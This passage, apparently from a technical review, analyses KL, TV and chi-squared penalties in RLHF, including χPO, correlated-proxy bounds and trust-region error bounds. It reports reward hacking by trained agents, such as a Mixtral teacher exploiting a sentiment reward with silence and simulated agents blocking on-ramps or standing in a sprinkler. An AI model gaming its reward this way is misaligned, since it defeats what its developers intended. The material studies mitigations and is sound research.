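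This can happen because KL has no triangle inequality. Suppose the reference matches the trusted people, except that with probability 0.001 it takes an action they never take, and the policy is identical to the reference. The KL from the policy to the reference is zero, and the KL from the people to the reference is about 0.001. But the KL from the policy to the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action they never take. Training an imitator minimises only the forward KL, which barely penalises small probabilities on such actions. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely. TV obeys a triangle inequality, but its bounds on rare events are too loose for this to help much.

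Cohen and colleagues then show how large the gap can be for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every possible program as an explanation of the data. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but it is of interest as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

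Their Theorem 1 concerns an event E that has not occurred in the history so far. Once E occurs, there is a policy that collects nearly the maximum reward and whose KL from the imitator is small if E and the reward are simple to describe.

The proof takes each program in the imitator's mixture and builds a twin. The twin behaves identically until E first happens, and from then on it pursues the reward as well as it can. Describing the twin takes Δ extra bits, enough to specify E, the reward, a target level of reward and a short search procedure. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights. When E does happen, the imitator still gives a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to switching into reward-seeking. A policy that makes the switch for certain has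 a ratio of at most about 2^Δ on everything it does, and so

KL ≤ Δ · log 2

in nats. (The paper divides by log 2 where the proof calls for multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is still true.) If Δ were 29 bits, the policy could switch for about 20 nats. The proof limits every ratio, so χ² is finite too, but it could be as large as 2²⁹, or 540 million. A modest χ² budget would let the policy switch only rarely.

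The bound doesn't depend on how many human actions the imitator has seen. More data only reduces the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, and the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. It compares this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A policy can also imitate the reference until something new happens, using none of its KL budget, and then use all of it. This is why the budget in the theorem covers the agent's lifetime rather than a single step.

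### Whether total variation would do better

Cohen and colleagues argue that a limit on TV would be worse than a limit on KL, even with a perfectly trustworthy reference. They prove that under a TV limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward. Moving a unit of probability adds the same amount to TV wherever it goes, so the policy moves as much probability as the limit allows to the action with the highest reward, even if the reference never takes that action. If that action is the one developers fear, a TV limit of 0.08 can let the policy take it 8 per cent of the time. With any finite KL, an action that is impossible under the reference stays impossible.

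That advantage is real but narrow, since a language model gives almost everything some probability, and a KL budget caps rare responses only logarithmically.

### The Mixtral experiment

To test whether something like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B, which was trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies and was also the teacher's reference model. A separate model rated how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

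At first they used the usual fixed penalty per token, but they couldn't tune it. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore designed a policy that takes a KL budget for the whole episode as an input and rations it. They trained this policy in three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had learned too little.

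With 20 nats of KL, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. The student then says nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many of them fit into 256 tokens, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Most of the KL came from the first few turns. Once the transcript shows mutual silence, Mixtral, the reference model, also predicts more silence, so continuing adds almost no KL. With 10 nats, the agent used the same strategy but succeeded only some of the time.

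GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one with less optimisation behind it:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

Doubling the episode length to 512 tokens while keeping the total KL budget the same halved the average KL per token. Empty responses were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The paper advises developers to consider total KL rather than KL per token.

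With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does only once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, episodes. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data. If they are right, the policy is further from the people than from the model that imitates them, as their argument predicts. However, this is a guess, and nobody measured how often such conversations occur in the data.

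The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent steering an imitator into a simple behaviour with a modest, one-time increase in KL. The authors acknowledge that it doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple, which the theory relies on. The sentiment reward was a deliberately poor proxy, and silence is a mild failure. But the reward was bounded and the failure was common and easy to see, so neither clipping the reward nor the light tails of current reward models would have prevented it.

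Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, which would keep a set of plausible models of the trusted people and give each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. If the true model is in the set, this reference never gives an action more probability than the people would, so a KL limit to it is at least as strict as a KL limit to the people themselves. Where the plausible models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent has to ask a person for help with the remaining probability. An earlier result by Cohen and others guarantees that these requests become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of such a reference for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

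## Training with a chi-squared penalty

Developers can also keep the usual reference model and change the penalty. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) propose adding χ² to the KL penalty, a method they call mixed χ² regularisation. They define χ² with a factor of one half, so in the convention used here their penalty is β · (KL + χ²/2).

### The largest ratio each penalty allows

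To find the best policy under a penalty, set the derivative of the objective to zero for each response. This gives

KL penalty: β · log w = reward − constant

mixed penalty: β · (w + log w) = reward − constant

The constant depends on the prompt and is whatever makes w average 1 under the reference.

Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Since w averages 1, at least one response has w ≤ 1, and therefore w + log w ≤ 1. No other response has a reward more than R above that one's, so every response satisfies w + log w ≤ 1 + R/β, and hence w ≤ 1 + R/β. The same argument for the KL penalty gives w ≤ exp(R/β).

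| R/β | KL penalty: exp(R/β) | Mixed penalty: 1 + R/β | Mixed penalty, solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 11 | 8.8 |
| 25 | 72 billion | 26 | 22.9 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 101 | 96.4 |

Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the reference model produces the rewarded response with probability 10⁻⁹. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy under a KL penalty produces it with probability 0.986. Under the mixed penalty, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

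The two penalties behave alike when w is small, because log w then dominates w + log w. Both optimal policies can make a response exponentially rarer but never reduce its probability to zero.

### Coverage and pessimism

Huang and colleagues study offline alignment, in which developers collect a fixed set of human comparisons between responses from the reference model. A reward model fitted to these comparisons may be accurate on typical responses and badly wrong on ones that the data hardly contain. How much this matters for a policy depends on its coverage coefficient:

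C = E_π[ w ] = 1 + χ²

(With their factor of one half, the right-hand side becomes 1 + 2χ².) A policy with C = 1 is the reference. At C = 100, the policy's responses are on average 100 times more likely under the policy than under the reference, so the data may provide little information about them.

Let ε be the reward model's root mean square error on responses from the reference. The model's average error under the policy is the reference average of w times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε · √(E_ref[w²]), which equals ε√C. A χ² penalty therefore penalizes roughly the quantity that bounds the error in the policy's estimated reward. In reinforcement learning, subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from an estimate is called pessimism.

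To see what this achieves, compare the learned policy with any other policy, the comparator. The learned policy maximises estimated reward minus β · χ². Its true average reward can then fall short of the comparator's by at most

ε√C* + β · χ²* + [ ε√C − β · χ² ]

where the stars mark the comparator's values. The bracket contains the learned policy's own divergence, which could be anything. But √C is at most 1 + √χ², and ε√χ² − β · χ² is never more than ε²/(4β). So the bracket is at most ε + ε²/(4β), however far the policy has moved. What remains depends only on ε, β and the comparator.

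With a KL penalty, the bracket would be ε√C − β · KL, which has no such limit because C can be very large when KL is very small. For the rare spike with ε = 0.1, ε√C is 3.2 and the KL is 0.0128. But the reward model would have to be wrong by about 3,000 on the spike to produce an average error of 3.2, so this case requires an unbounded reward.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows that less extreme policies cause trouble with bounded rewards. Suppose there are four possible responses and 1,000 comparisons. A safe response has probability ½ under the reference and reward ½. Two rare responses each have probability 1/2,000. One has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which. The fourth response has the remaining probability and reward 0. With probability 0.14, neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner has to guess and may guess wrong.

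At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy trained on a wrong guess gives the worthless rare response 96 per cent of the time, and its average reward is 0.02. With the mixed penalty, the same β and the same wrong guess, the policy gives that response 0.5 per cent of the time, and its average reward is 0.497. The KL version does better with a larger β, but its average reward peaks at 0.47, when β is about 0.14. Huang and colleagues find that even with the best β for each penalty, the KL version approaches the value of the safe response exponentially more slowly than the mixed version as the data grow.

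### χPO, a change to the DPO loss

Huang and colleagues turn the mixed penalty into a training method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), by changing one term of DPO. Both methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their rewards. Under a KL penalty, the equation for the optimal policy gives d = β · (log w_a − log w_b), because the unknown constant cancels. DPO substitutes this expression for d and trains the policy to maximise the probability of the recorded preferences.

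This derivation fails for χ² alone. Under a pure χ² penalty, the optimal ratio w is linear in the reward, except that it is 0 wherever the line would fall below zero. Suppose the reference gives a good and a bad response equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.4 (with the factor of one half in the penalty). The optimal ratios are 2 and 0. They would still be 2 and 0 if the rewards differed by 2, so the policy does not determine the reward difference.

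Adding KL repairs this, because log w goes to minus infinity as w goes to zero, which keeps every probability positive. In the loss, χPO replaces log w with

φ(w) = w + log w

and clips the difference β · (φ(w_a) − φ(w_b)) to between −2R and 2R. The KL term can have any positive weight up to that of the χ² term without affecting the guarantee. Its job is to make the equation solvable, while the χ² term supplies the pessimism. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which adds numerical ratings to the preference data, offers the same combination as an option and also keeps the KL term, although χ² already penalises large ratios more.

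### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main theorem bounds how far the policy trained with χPO can fall short of a comparator with coverage coefficient C*. With probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, the shortfall is, up to a constant, at most

B · e^(2R) · √( C* · log(N/δ) / n )

where n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of policies the training could produce, and B bounds the implicit rewards, meaning the differences β · (φ(w_a) − φ(w_b)). Coverage enters only through the comparator. The trained policy therefore competes with any policy that the data cover well, even if other policies in the class are covered badly. Comparable bounds for DPO involve the worst coverage of any policy in the class.

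The theorem has several conditions:

- The preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The class of policies contains the optimal policy for the mixed penalty (realizability).
- The implicit rewards are bounded for every policy in the class.

The bound on implicit rewards also caps every ratio in the class at roughly B/β, which appears to assume the conclusion. Huang and colleagues reply that the optimal policy under the mixed penalty satisfies such a cap anyway. The KL-optimal policy can have ratios near exp(R/β), and when it does, a class with a much lower cap cannot contain it.

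The factor e^(2R) weakens the guarantee for rewards with a wide range. Going from R = 1 to R = 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about nine million, before counting any change in B. The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model and affects the earlier analyses too. At a reward difference of 5, the model predicts that people prefer the higher-reward response 99.3 per cent of the time, so a few comparisons reveal little about the exact difference.

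The best β depends on the comparator's coverage, which developers don't know. A default β proportional to 1/√n removes the need to know it, but the bound on the shortfall then grows with C* instead of √C*, which makes it ten times weaker at C* = 100. The paper also proves that if preferences may not come from a single reward, for example because they are circular, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the comparator's coverage.

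### χPO against DPO on summarisation

In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. The reference model was a fine-tuned Pythia with one billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' summaries beat a baseline. The table gives percentage win rates, with standard errors over three seeds.

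| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With the standard DPO setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, DPO and χPO perform about equally well. χPO's advantage appears when training is longer or the penalty is weaker, and it is very large at β = 0.005. The experiment therefore supports the claim that χPO is more robust, but not that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned. Overtraining still hurts χPO, whose win rate falls to 48 per cent after four passes at β = 0.05.

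Comparing the methods at equal β favours χPO somewhat, because its mixed penalty is stricter at the same coefficient. Huang and colleagues report that χPO stayed much closer to the reference in KL at the same β. The table doesn't include a comparison at equal KL, which would separate the effect of the penalty's strictness from the effect of its shape.

A χ² penalty can also work without training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a sampler, InferenceTimePessimism, that draws responses from the reference model and selects among them so that its output follows the optimal policy for a pure χ² penalty. In best-of-n sampling, increasing n both widens the search and strengthens selection for high proxy scores. InferenceTimePessimism controls the two separately. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes InferenceTimePessimism's linear reweighting as the more pessimistic strategy and seeks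 a strategy between it and more aggressive selection.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

χPO deals with errors that arise from limited data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy that could be wrong for any reason. They observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under familiar behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. An agent that controls some of the cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway clear and leaves everyone on the ramps waiting.

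The formal definition of reward hacking requires the proxy and true rewards to be correlated under a base policy, which serves as the reference. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy earns. The two rewards can still differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely shows.

Write U for the proxy and V for the true reward, both shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Let ρ be their correlation. The proxy then splits into two parts:

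U = ρV + E

The remainder E has mean 0 under the base policy and is uncorrelated with V. Since U has variance 1 and ρV has variance ρ², the variance of E is 1 − ρ².

Let G be the proxy's average under the new policy, which is also its gain, because the average under the base policy is 0. Averaging the split gives G = ρ · (true gain) + (average of E). By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on a change in an average score, the average of E is at most its standard deviation times √χ². Rearranging gives the theorem:

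true gain ≥ ( G − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ² ) / ρ

The right-hand side depends on the true reward only through its correlation ρ with the proxy. Multiplying by ρ and returning to the proxy's original units gives a training objective, the proxy reward minus a coefficient times √χ². The coefficient is √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a proxy more strongly correlated with the true reward needs a weaker penalty. The result requires both rewards to have finite variance, since the correlation is otherwise undefined.

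The same Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits G to √χ². The guaranteed gain is therefore positive only if the policy achieves at least √(1 − ρ²) times the largest proxy gain possible at its χ². That fraction is 44 per cent for ρ = 0.9, 80 per cent for 0.6 and 95 per cent for 0.3. The broad shift, scored +1 on its first group and −1 on its second, achieves the largest possible gain, G = √χ² = 0.16. If ρ = 0.6, the theorem guarantees it a true gain of 0.053 standard deviations.

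Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any ρ there are environments where some policy improves on the base policy under both the proxy and true rewards, yet no policy makes the bound positive. In those environments, optimising the bound would leave the agent with its base policy. They also construct environments where the policy that maximises the bound is optimal under the true reward. Since the bound is 0 at the base policy, maximising it never produces a policy worse than the base policy, provided that ρ and χ² are measured correctly.

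### Actions and visited states

The theorem applies to occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the states it visits and the actions it takes there, with later steps weighted less. RLHF instead penalises the difference between action distributions, the probabilities of the next action in each state. Over many steps, small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in the states it reaches. In a simulation of insulin treatment, for example, an agent can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that its action distribution hardly changes but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

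Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no f-divergence penalty on action distributions, however it is scaled, can give a general guarantee like theirs. Their counterexample includes a good state from which an agent can move permanently to a bad one. Suppose the base policy leaves the good state with probability 1 per cent per step, a second policy leaves it with probability 2 per cent, and the discount factor is 0.99. The KL between their action distributions in that state is only 0.004 nats, but the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in these two states rises from one half to two thirds. If the proxy rewards the bad state, the penalised objective rises while the true reward falls.

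When a language model answers a single prompt and the whole response counts as one action, the two kinds of divergence are equal for every choice of f-divergence. If each token counts as an action instead, Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two are still equal for KL, because only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text. They expect the two to differ when models learn from multi-turn conversations or tool use, where the next state also depends on a person or a program.

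Occupancy measures are harder to penalise, because nobody can directly compute the ratio of two policies' visits to a state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output estimates the log-ratio. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), uses this estimate to reduce the reward for behaviour that is rare under the base policy.

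### Experiments with χ² and KL penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested χ² and KL penalties in five environments:

- **Traffic:** the proxy uses speed in place of commute time.
- **Pandemic:** an agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- **Glucose:** the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- **RLHF:** a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
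- **Gridworld:** a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also pays it to stand in a sprinkler from which all of them look watered.

The table shows the median true reward over five seeds at the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action distribution, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
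| Action distribution, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| State occupancy, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State-action occupancy, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
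| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy in every environment. Penalising occupancy measures instead of action distributions made a large difference in glucose, pandemic and the gridworld. Switching from KL to χ² mattered less. χ² did better in eight of the thirteen direct comparisons, including all four that used state-action occupancy, the version in the theorem. KL did better in three of the five that used action distributions. KL on state occupancy gave the best pandemic result and also beat χ² on state occupancy in traffic, although its traffic results varied greatly between seeds.

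In the RLHF comparison, which is the most relevant to language models, the χ² penalty led by only 0.13, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for χ². The χ² results were more consistent, but five seeds are weak evidence that χ² typically does better. The "true" reward was itself a reward model, and the researchers did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too.

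Laidlaw and colleagues also report that χ² worked over a wider range of coefficients. That could matter more in practice than the best score, because they chose the best coefficient using the true reward, which a developer usually can't observe.

### The worst true reward consistent with the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same definition further. They consider every true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the notation above, the worst case is

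true gain ≥ ρ · G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²)

The penalty now applies to χ² − G², the part of the policy's movement that doesn't raise the proxy. For the broad shift, this part is zero, and the guaranteed gain at ρ = 0.6 rises from 0.053 to 0.096. The new bound is positive for exactly the same policies as the old one, but it guarantees them a larger gain and can rank them differently.

Liu and colleagues also found that, in practice, ORPO's discriminator received few updates per training step and estimated the ratios poorly, so the agent still visited states that the base policy never reached. Training the discriminator for longer made these visits much rarer and improved the worst-case results. Across the environments, their own method had the best worst-case reward and a competitive true reward. The true reward is the more informative result because the method optimises worst-case reward.

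A broader test in the traffic and pandemic environments used 1,000 sampled true rewards at each of several correlations with the proxy. The paper's method had the highest average true reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. A version restricted to rewards built from known features was less cautious, but it lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features that the proxy lacked.

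Choosing ρ remains a problem. Liu and colleagues pick the value whose policy has the best worst-case reward, rather than selecting it by the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. But the worst case depends on the assumed ρ, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when the actual correlation is unknown.

### Other work on alternatives to KL

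Theory has advanced faster than experiments. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) treats the whole family of f-divergences together and proposes two exploration strategies for it. It cites the mixed χ² penalty as a stronger regulariser than KL.

Online methods that collect new preference data often add a bonus for exploring responses that are rare under the reference. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that a common form of this bonus instead pulls the policy back to the reference. The result holds for KL, χ² and many other divergences, so switching from KL to χ² doesn't fix the bonus.

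According to *ARMOR* (2026), existing work on training with verifiable rewards uses other divergences mainly to preserve diversity or encourage exploration. *ARMOR* addresses late overoptimisation, where the training reward keeps rising while validation accuracy collapses, by adding off-policy anchor samples to the training data. The evidence for χ² penalties therefore comes mostly from preference data and simulated control tasks, and it may not carry over to reasoning models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes that many alternative regularisers appear in one line of research and are gone by its next model, which is a more general reason for caution.

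### Conservatism, estimation and the need for a capable reference

A penalty that stops a policy from adopting a rare exploit also stops it from adopting a rare good answer. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer receives a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy solves the problem 96 per cent of the time under a KL penalty, but only 0.9 per cent of the time under the mixed penalty.

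A fair comparison requires lowering the mixed penalty's β until it allows the same improvement as the KL penalty. On this problem, the mixed penalty reaches 96 per cent at a β of about 0.001. A rewarded exploit that the reference shows once in a billion responses then reaches a probability of about one in a million, compared with 22 in a million under the KL penalty at β = 0.1. For the same improvement, the mixed penalty therefore keeps the exploit about 23 times less likely in this example, a far smaller advantage than a comparison at equal β suggests.

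The protection is also weakest against flaws that the reference already shows fairly often. If the reference tricks its grader in 1 per cent of responses, the mixed penalty at β = 0.1 lets the rate rise to 8.7 per cent. Weakening the penalty so that the policy can learn hard problems would let the rate rise much further.

Estimation is a second problem. For a single response from a language model, w can be computed from both models' probabilities. But a response with w = 1,000,000 would incur a mixed penalty of about 50,000 at β = 0.05, enough for one sample to dominate an update. χPO's clipping limits this effect. For occupancy measures, the ratio itself must be estimated. Liu and colleagues prove an error bound for this estimate that shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. In pandemic and glucose, their discriminator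 gave small ratios for every policy. They suggest that the network was not fully trained or could not capture rare events outside the base policy's behaviour, which a χ² penalty depends on detecting.

The cap on ratios also means the reference policy limits how good the trained policy can be. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reference policy is close to optimal and the bound is positive, the trained policy is close to optimal too. If the reference policy is poor, staying near it gives up much of the possible improvement. In the traffic and glucose environments, the best penalised policy achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, compared with only 21 per cent in the pandemic environment.

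Developers could replace the reference with the improved policy and train again. The caps would then multiply, so three rounds at R/β = 10 would allow a ratio of about 680, compared with 8.8 for one round. But each round's guarantee would be relative only to the policy from the previous round. Under each new reference, either the proxy would have to correlate with the true reward or the preference data would have to cover the relevant responses.

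## From single tokens to whole responses

Training code compares two models one token at a time, but the budgets and caps discussed so far apply to whole responses. Over a response, the per-token KL values add up, TV is at most the sum of the per-token TV values, and the per-token values of 1 + χ² multiply.

### How each divergence accumulates

The probability ratio of a response is the product of its tokens' ratios:

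w = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T

Here T is the number of tokens, and w_t compares the policy with the reference on token t, given the prompt and all earlier tokens.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging over the policy's responses then gives the chain rule:

KL = (average KL at token 1) + … + (average KL at token T)

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model over whole responses equals the sum of the per-token KLs along a response, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. Each per-token KL compares the two models' next-token distributions in one context. This equality holds exactly, even though each token depends on the earlier ones. A context that the policy never reaches adds nothing to the total, however much the models disagree there.

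For TV, we can generate one response from each model side by side, choosing the tokens jointly so that they agree as often as possible. While the two texts agree, they share a context, so their next tokens differ with probability equal to the TV in that context. The texts differ only if they differ at some token, so the TV between whole responses is at most the sum over positions of the average token TV. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same inequality by replacing one model's token probabilities with the other's, one position at a time.

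For χ², recall that 1 + χ² is the average of w² over responses from the reference. Suppose the token χ² has the same value c in every context. Given the earlier tokens, the last one then multiplies the average of w² by 1 + c. Repeating this for every token gives

1 + χ² = (1 + c)^T

If c is only an upper bound on the token χ², the right-hand side is also an upper bound. The average token χ² doesn't determine the total, because the total weights each context by the square of the probability ratio accumulated so far. A large token χ² therefore matters most where that ratio is already large.

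### A small change at each of 4,096 tokens

Suppose a response has 4,096 independent tokens, and for each one the policy multiplies half of the reference model's probability mass by 1.0316 and the other half by 0.9684. The χ² divergence per token is 0.0316², or about 0.001.

| | One token | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.016 | 0.69 |
| KL, in nats | 0.0005 | 2.05 |
| χ² | 0.001 | 59 |
| log(1 + χ²) | 0.001 | 4.09 |
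| Log of the largest ratio | 0.031 | 128 |

(The TV of 0.69 comes from treating the sum of the token log-ratios as normally distributed.)

A KL of 0.0005 nats per token would look negligible in a training log, but over the whole response it adds up to about 2.05. Pinsker's inequality then bounds TV by 1.01, which is uninformative because TV cannot exceed 1. Summing the token TVs gives an even looser bound of 65, while Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.93. Doubling the response length doubles the KL to 4.1 and squares 1 + χ², which raises χ² to about 3,600.

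Every token ratio in this example is within 4 per cent of 1, so none is a rare spike. The large χ² comes from thousands of small log-ratios that happen to add up in some responses instead of cancelling. A large χ² over a long response is therefore not good evidence of a rare exploit. A fixed χ² limit is also very strict for long responses. A limit of 0.1 on a 4,096-token response leaves about 0.00002 per token, so a penalty on whole-response χ² discourages length as well as rare behaviour.

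How fast TV grows with response length depends on the kind of change. In a broad shift, the policy makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. These changes partly cancel over a response, so TV grows at first with the square root of the length. Over ten tokens it is about 0.04, a quarter of the sum of the per-token TVs. If the policy instead put the same 0.016 of probability at each step on tokens the reference never writes, nothing would cancel, and the TV after ten tokens would be 0.15.

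### The rollout policy and the trust region

The same arithmetic also applies when comparing the policy with the rollout policy, π_roll, which generated its training samples. In each round of training, an inference program generates a batch of responses, and a separate training program uses them to update the policy one or more times.

The policy differs from π_roll after the first update, and often before it. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) lists three causes. The inference and training programs round numbers differently. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding error can change which subnetworks process a token, and the token's probability can be 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. When generation and training run in parallel, the samples may come from a model that is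 several updates old.

The symbol ρ denotes the ratio of the policy's probability to the rollout policy's. The mathematics is the same as for w, but the comparison has a different purpose. Distance from the rollout policy determines whether the current samples can still be used to estimate the policy's expected reward. A trust region is the set of policies for which this estimate is reliable.

A trust region doesn't replace a limit on distance from the reference, because the rollout policy changes during training. If each batch lets the probability of some response grow by a factor of 1.28, that probability can grow ten-million-fold in 66 batches.

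### The surrogate objective and its error

In principle, samples from the rollout policy are enough to evaluate any policy that stays within its support. Multiply each response's reward R by ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T and take the average. But the variance of that product is the χ² between whole responses, 59 in the example above, so the estimate is very noisy. Algorithms therefore optimise a simpler surrogate, which adds up the changes in the token ratios:

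L = E_roll[ R · ((ρ₁ − 1) + … + (ρ_T − 1)) ]

With two tokens, the exact change in average reward depends on ρ₁ρ₂ − 1, which equals (ρ₁ − 1) + (ρ₂ − 1) + (ρ₁ − 1)(ρ₂ − 1). The surrogate drops the last term, which is a product of two small numbers when the policies are close but can take any value when they aren't.

Schulman, Levine and others turned this into a training method in 2015, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). In the form that Qi and colleagues give, its guarantee is

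true gain ≥ surrogate gain − ( 2ξγ / (1 − γ)² ) · ε²

where ε is the largest TV between the two policies' action distributions in any state, and ξ is the largest advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action can be than the policy's average in that state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective length. Both sides are zero when the policy equals the rollout policy, so any policy that makes the right-hand side positive is a guaranteed improvement.

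Language-model training usually has no discount. With γ = 1 the penalty is infinite, so Qi and colleagues derive a version for responses of at most T tokens. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest token TV in any context. The surrogate's error is a sum over tokens, in which token t contributes the average of

R · (ρ_t − 1) · (ρ_{t+1} ⋯ ρ_T − 1)

The average of |ρ_t − 1| is twice the token TV, so it is at most 2ε. Given the text so far, the average size of the last factor is twice the TV between the two policies' continuations, which the sum rule limits to 2(T − t)ε. Multiplying these and adding over all tokens gives

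|error| ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε²

Pinsker's inequality turns this into T(T − 1)δ, where δ is the largest token KL. (Li and colleagues measure KL from the rollout policy to the policy, the reverse of the direction used in the rest of this report, but Pinsker's inequality holds in both directions.) At δ = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 0.99 for 100 tokens and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens. An average reward between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, so the second bound is vacuous.

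### Tighter bounds for long responses

Li and colleagues start from another way of splitting the error, in which each token contributes at most

4 · (largest token TV) · (TV between the contexts that the two policies reach)

In the classical bound, the second TV grows by ε per token. At δ = 10⁻⁴, it passes 1, the maximum possible TV, after about 142 tokens, and any further growth is meaningless. Capping it at 1 is alone enough to lower the bound from 1,677 to 114.

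Their Pinsker-Marginal bound uses the chain rule instead. The KL between the contexts at token t is at most (t − 1)δ, so by Pinsker's inequality their TV is at most √((t − 1)δ/2). This grows only with the square root of the position and reaches 0.45 at the last of 4,096 tokens. Adding up the contributions gives about

|error| ≤ (4/3) · T^(3/2) · δ

which is 35.

The Mixed bound uses D, the KL of the whole response, for every position at once:

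|error| ≤ 2T · √(δ · D)

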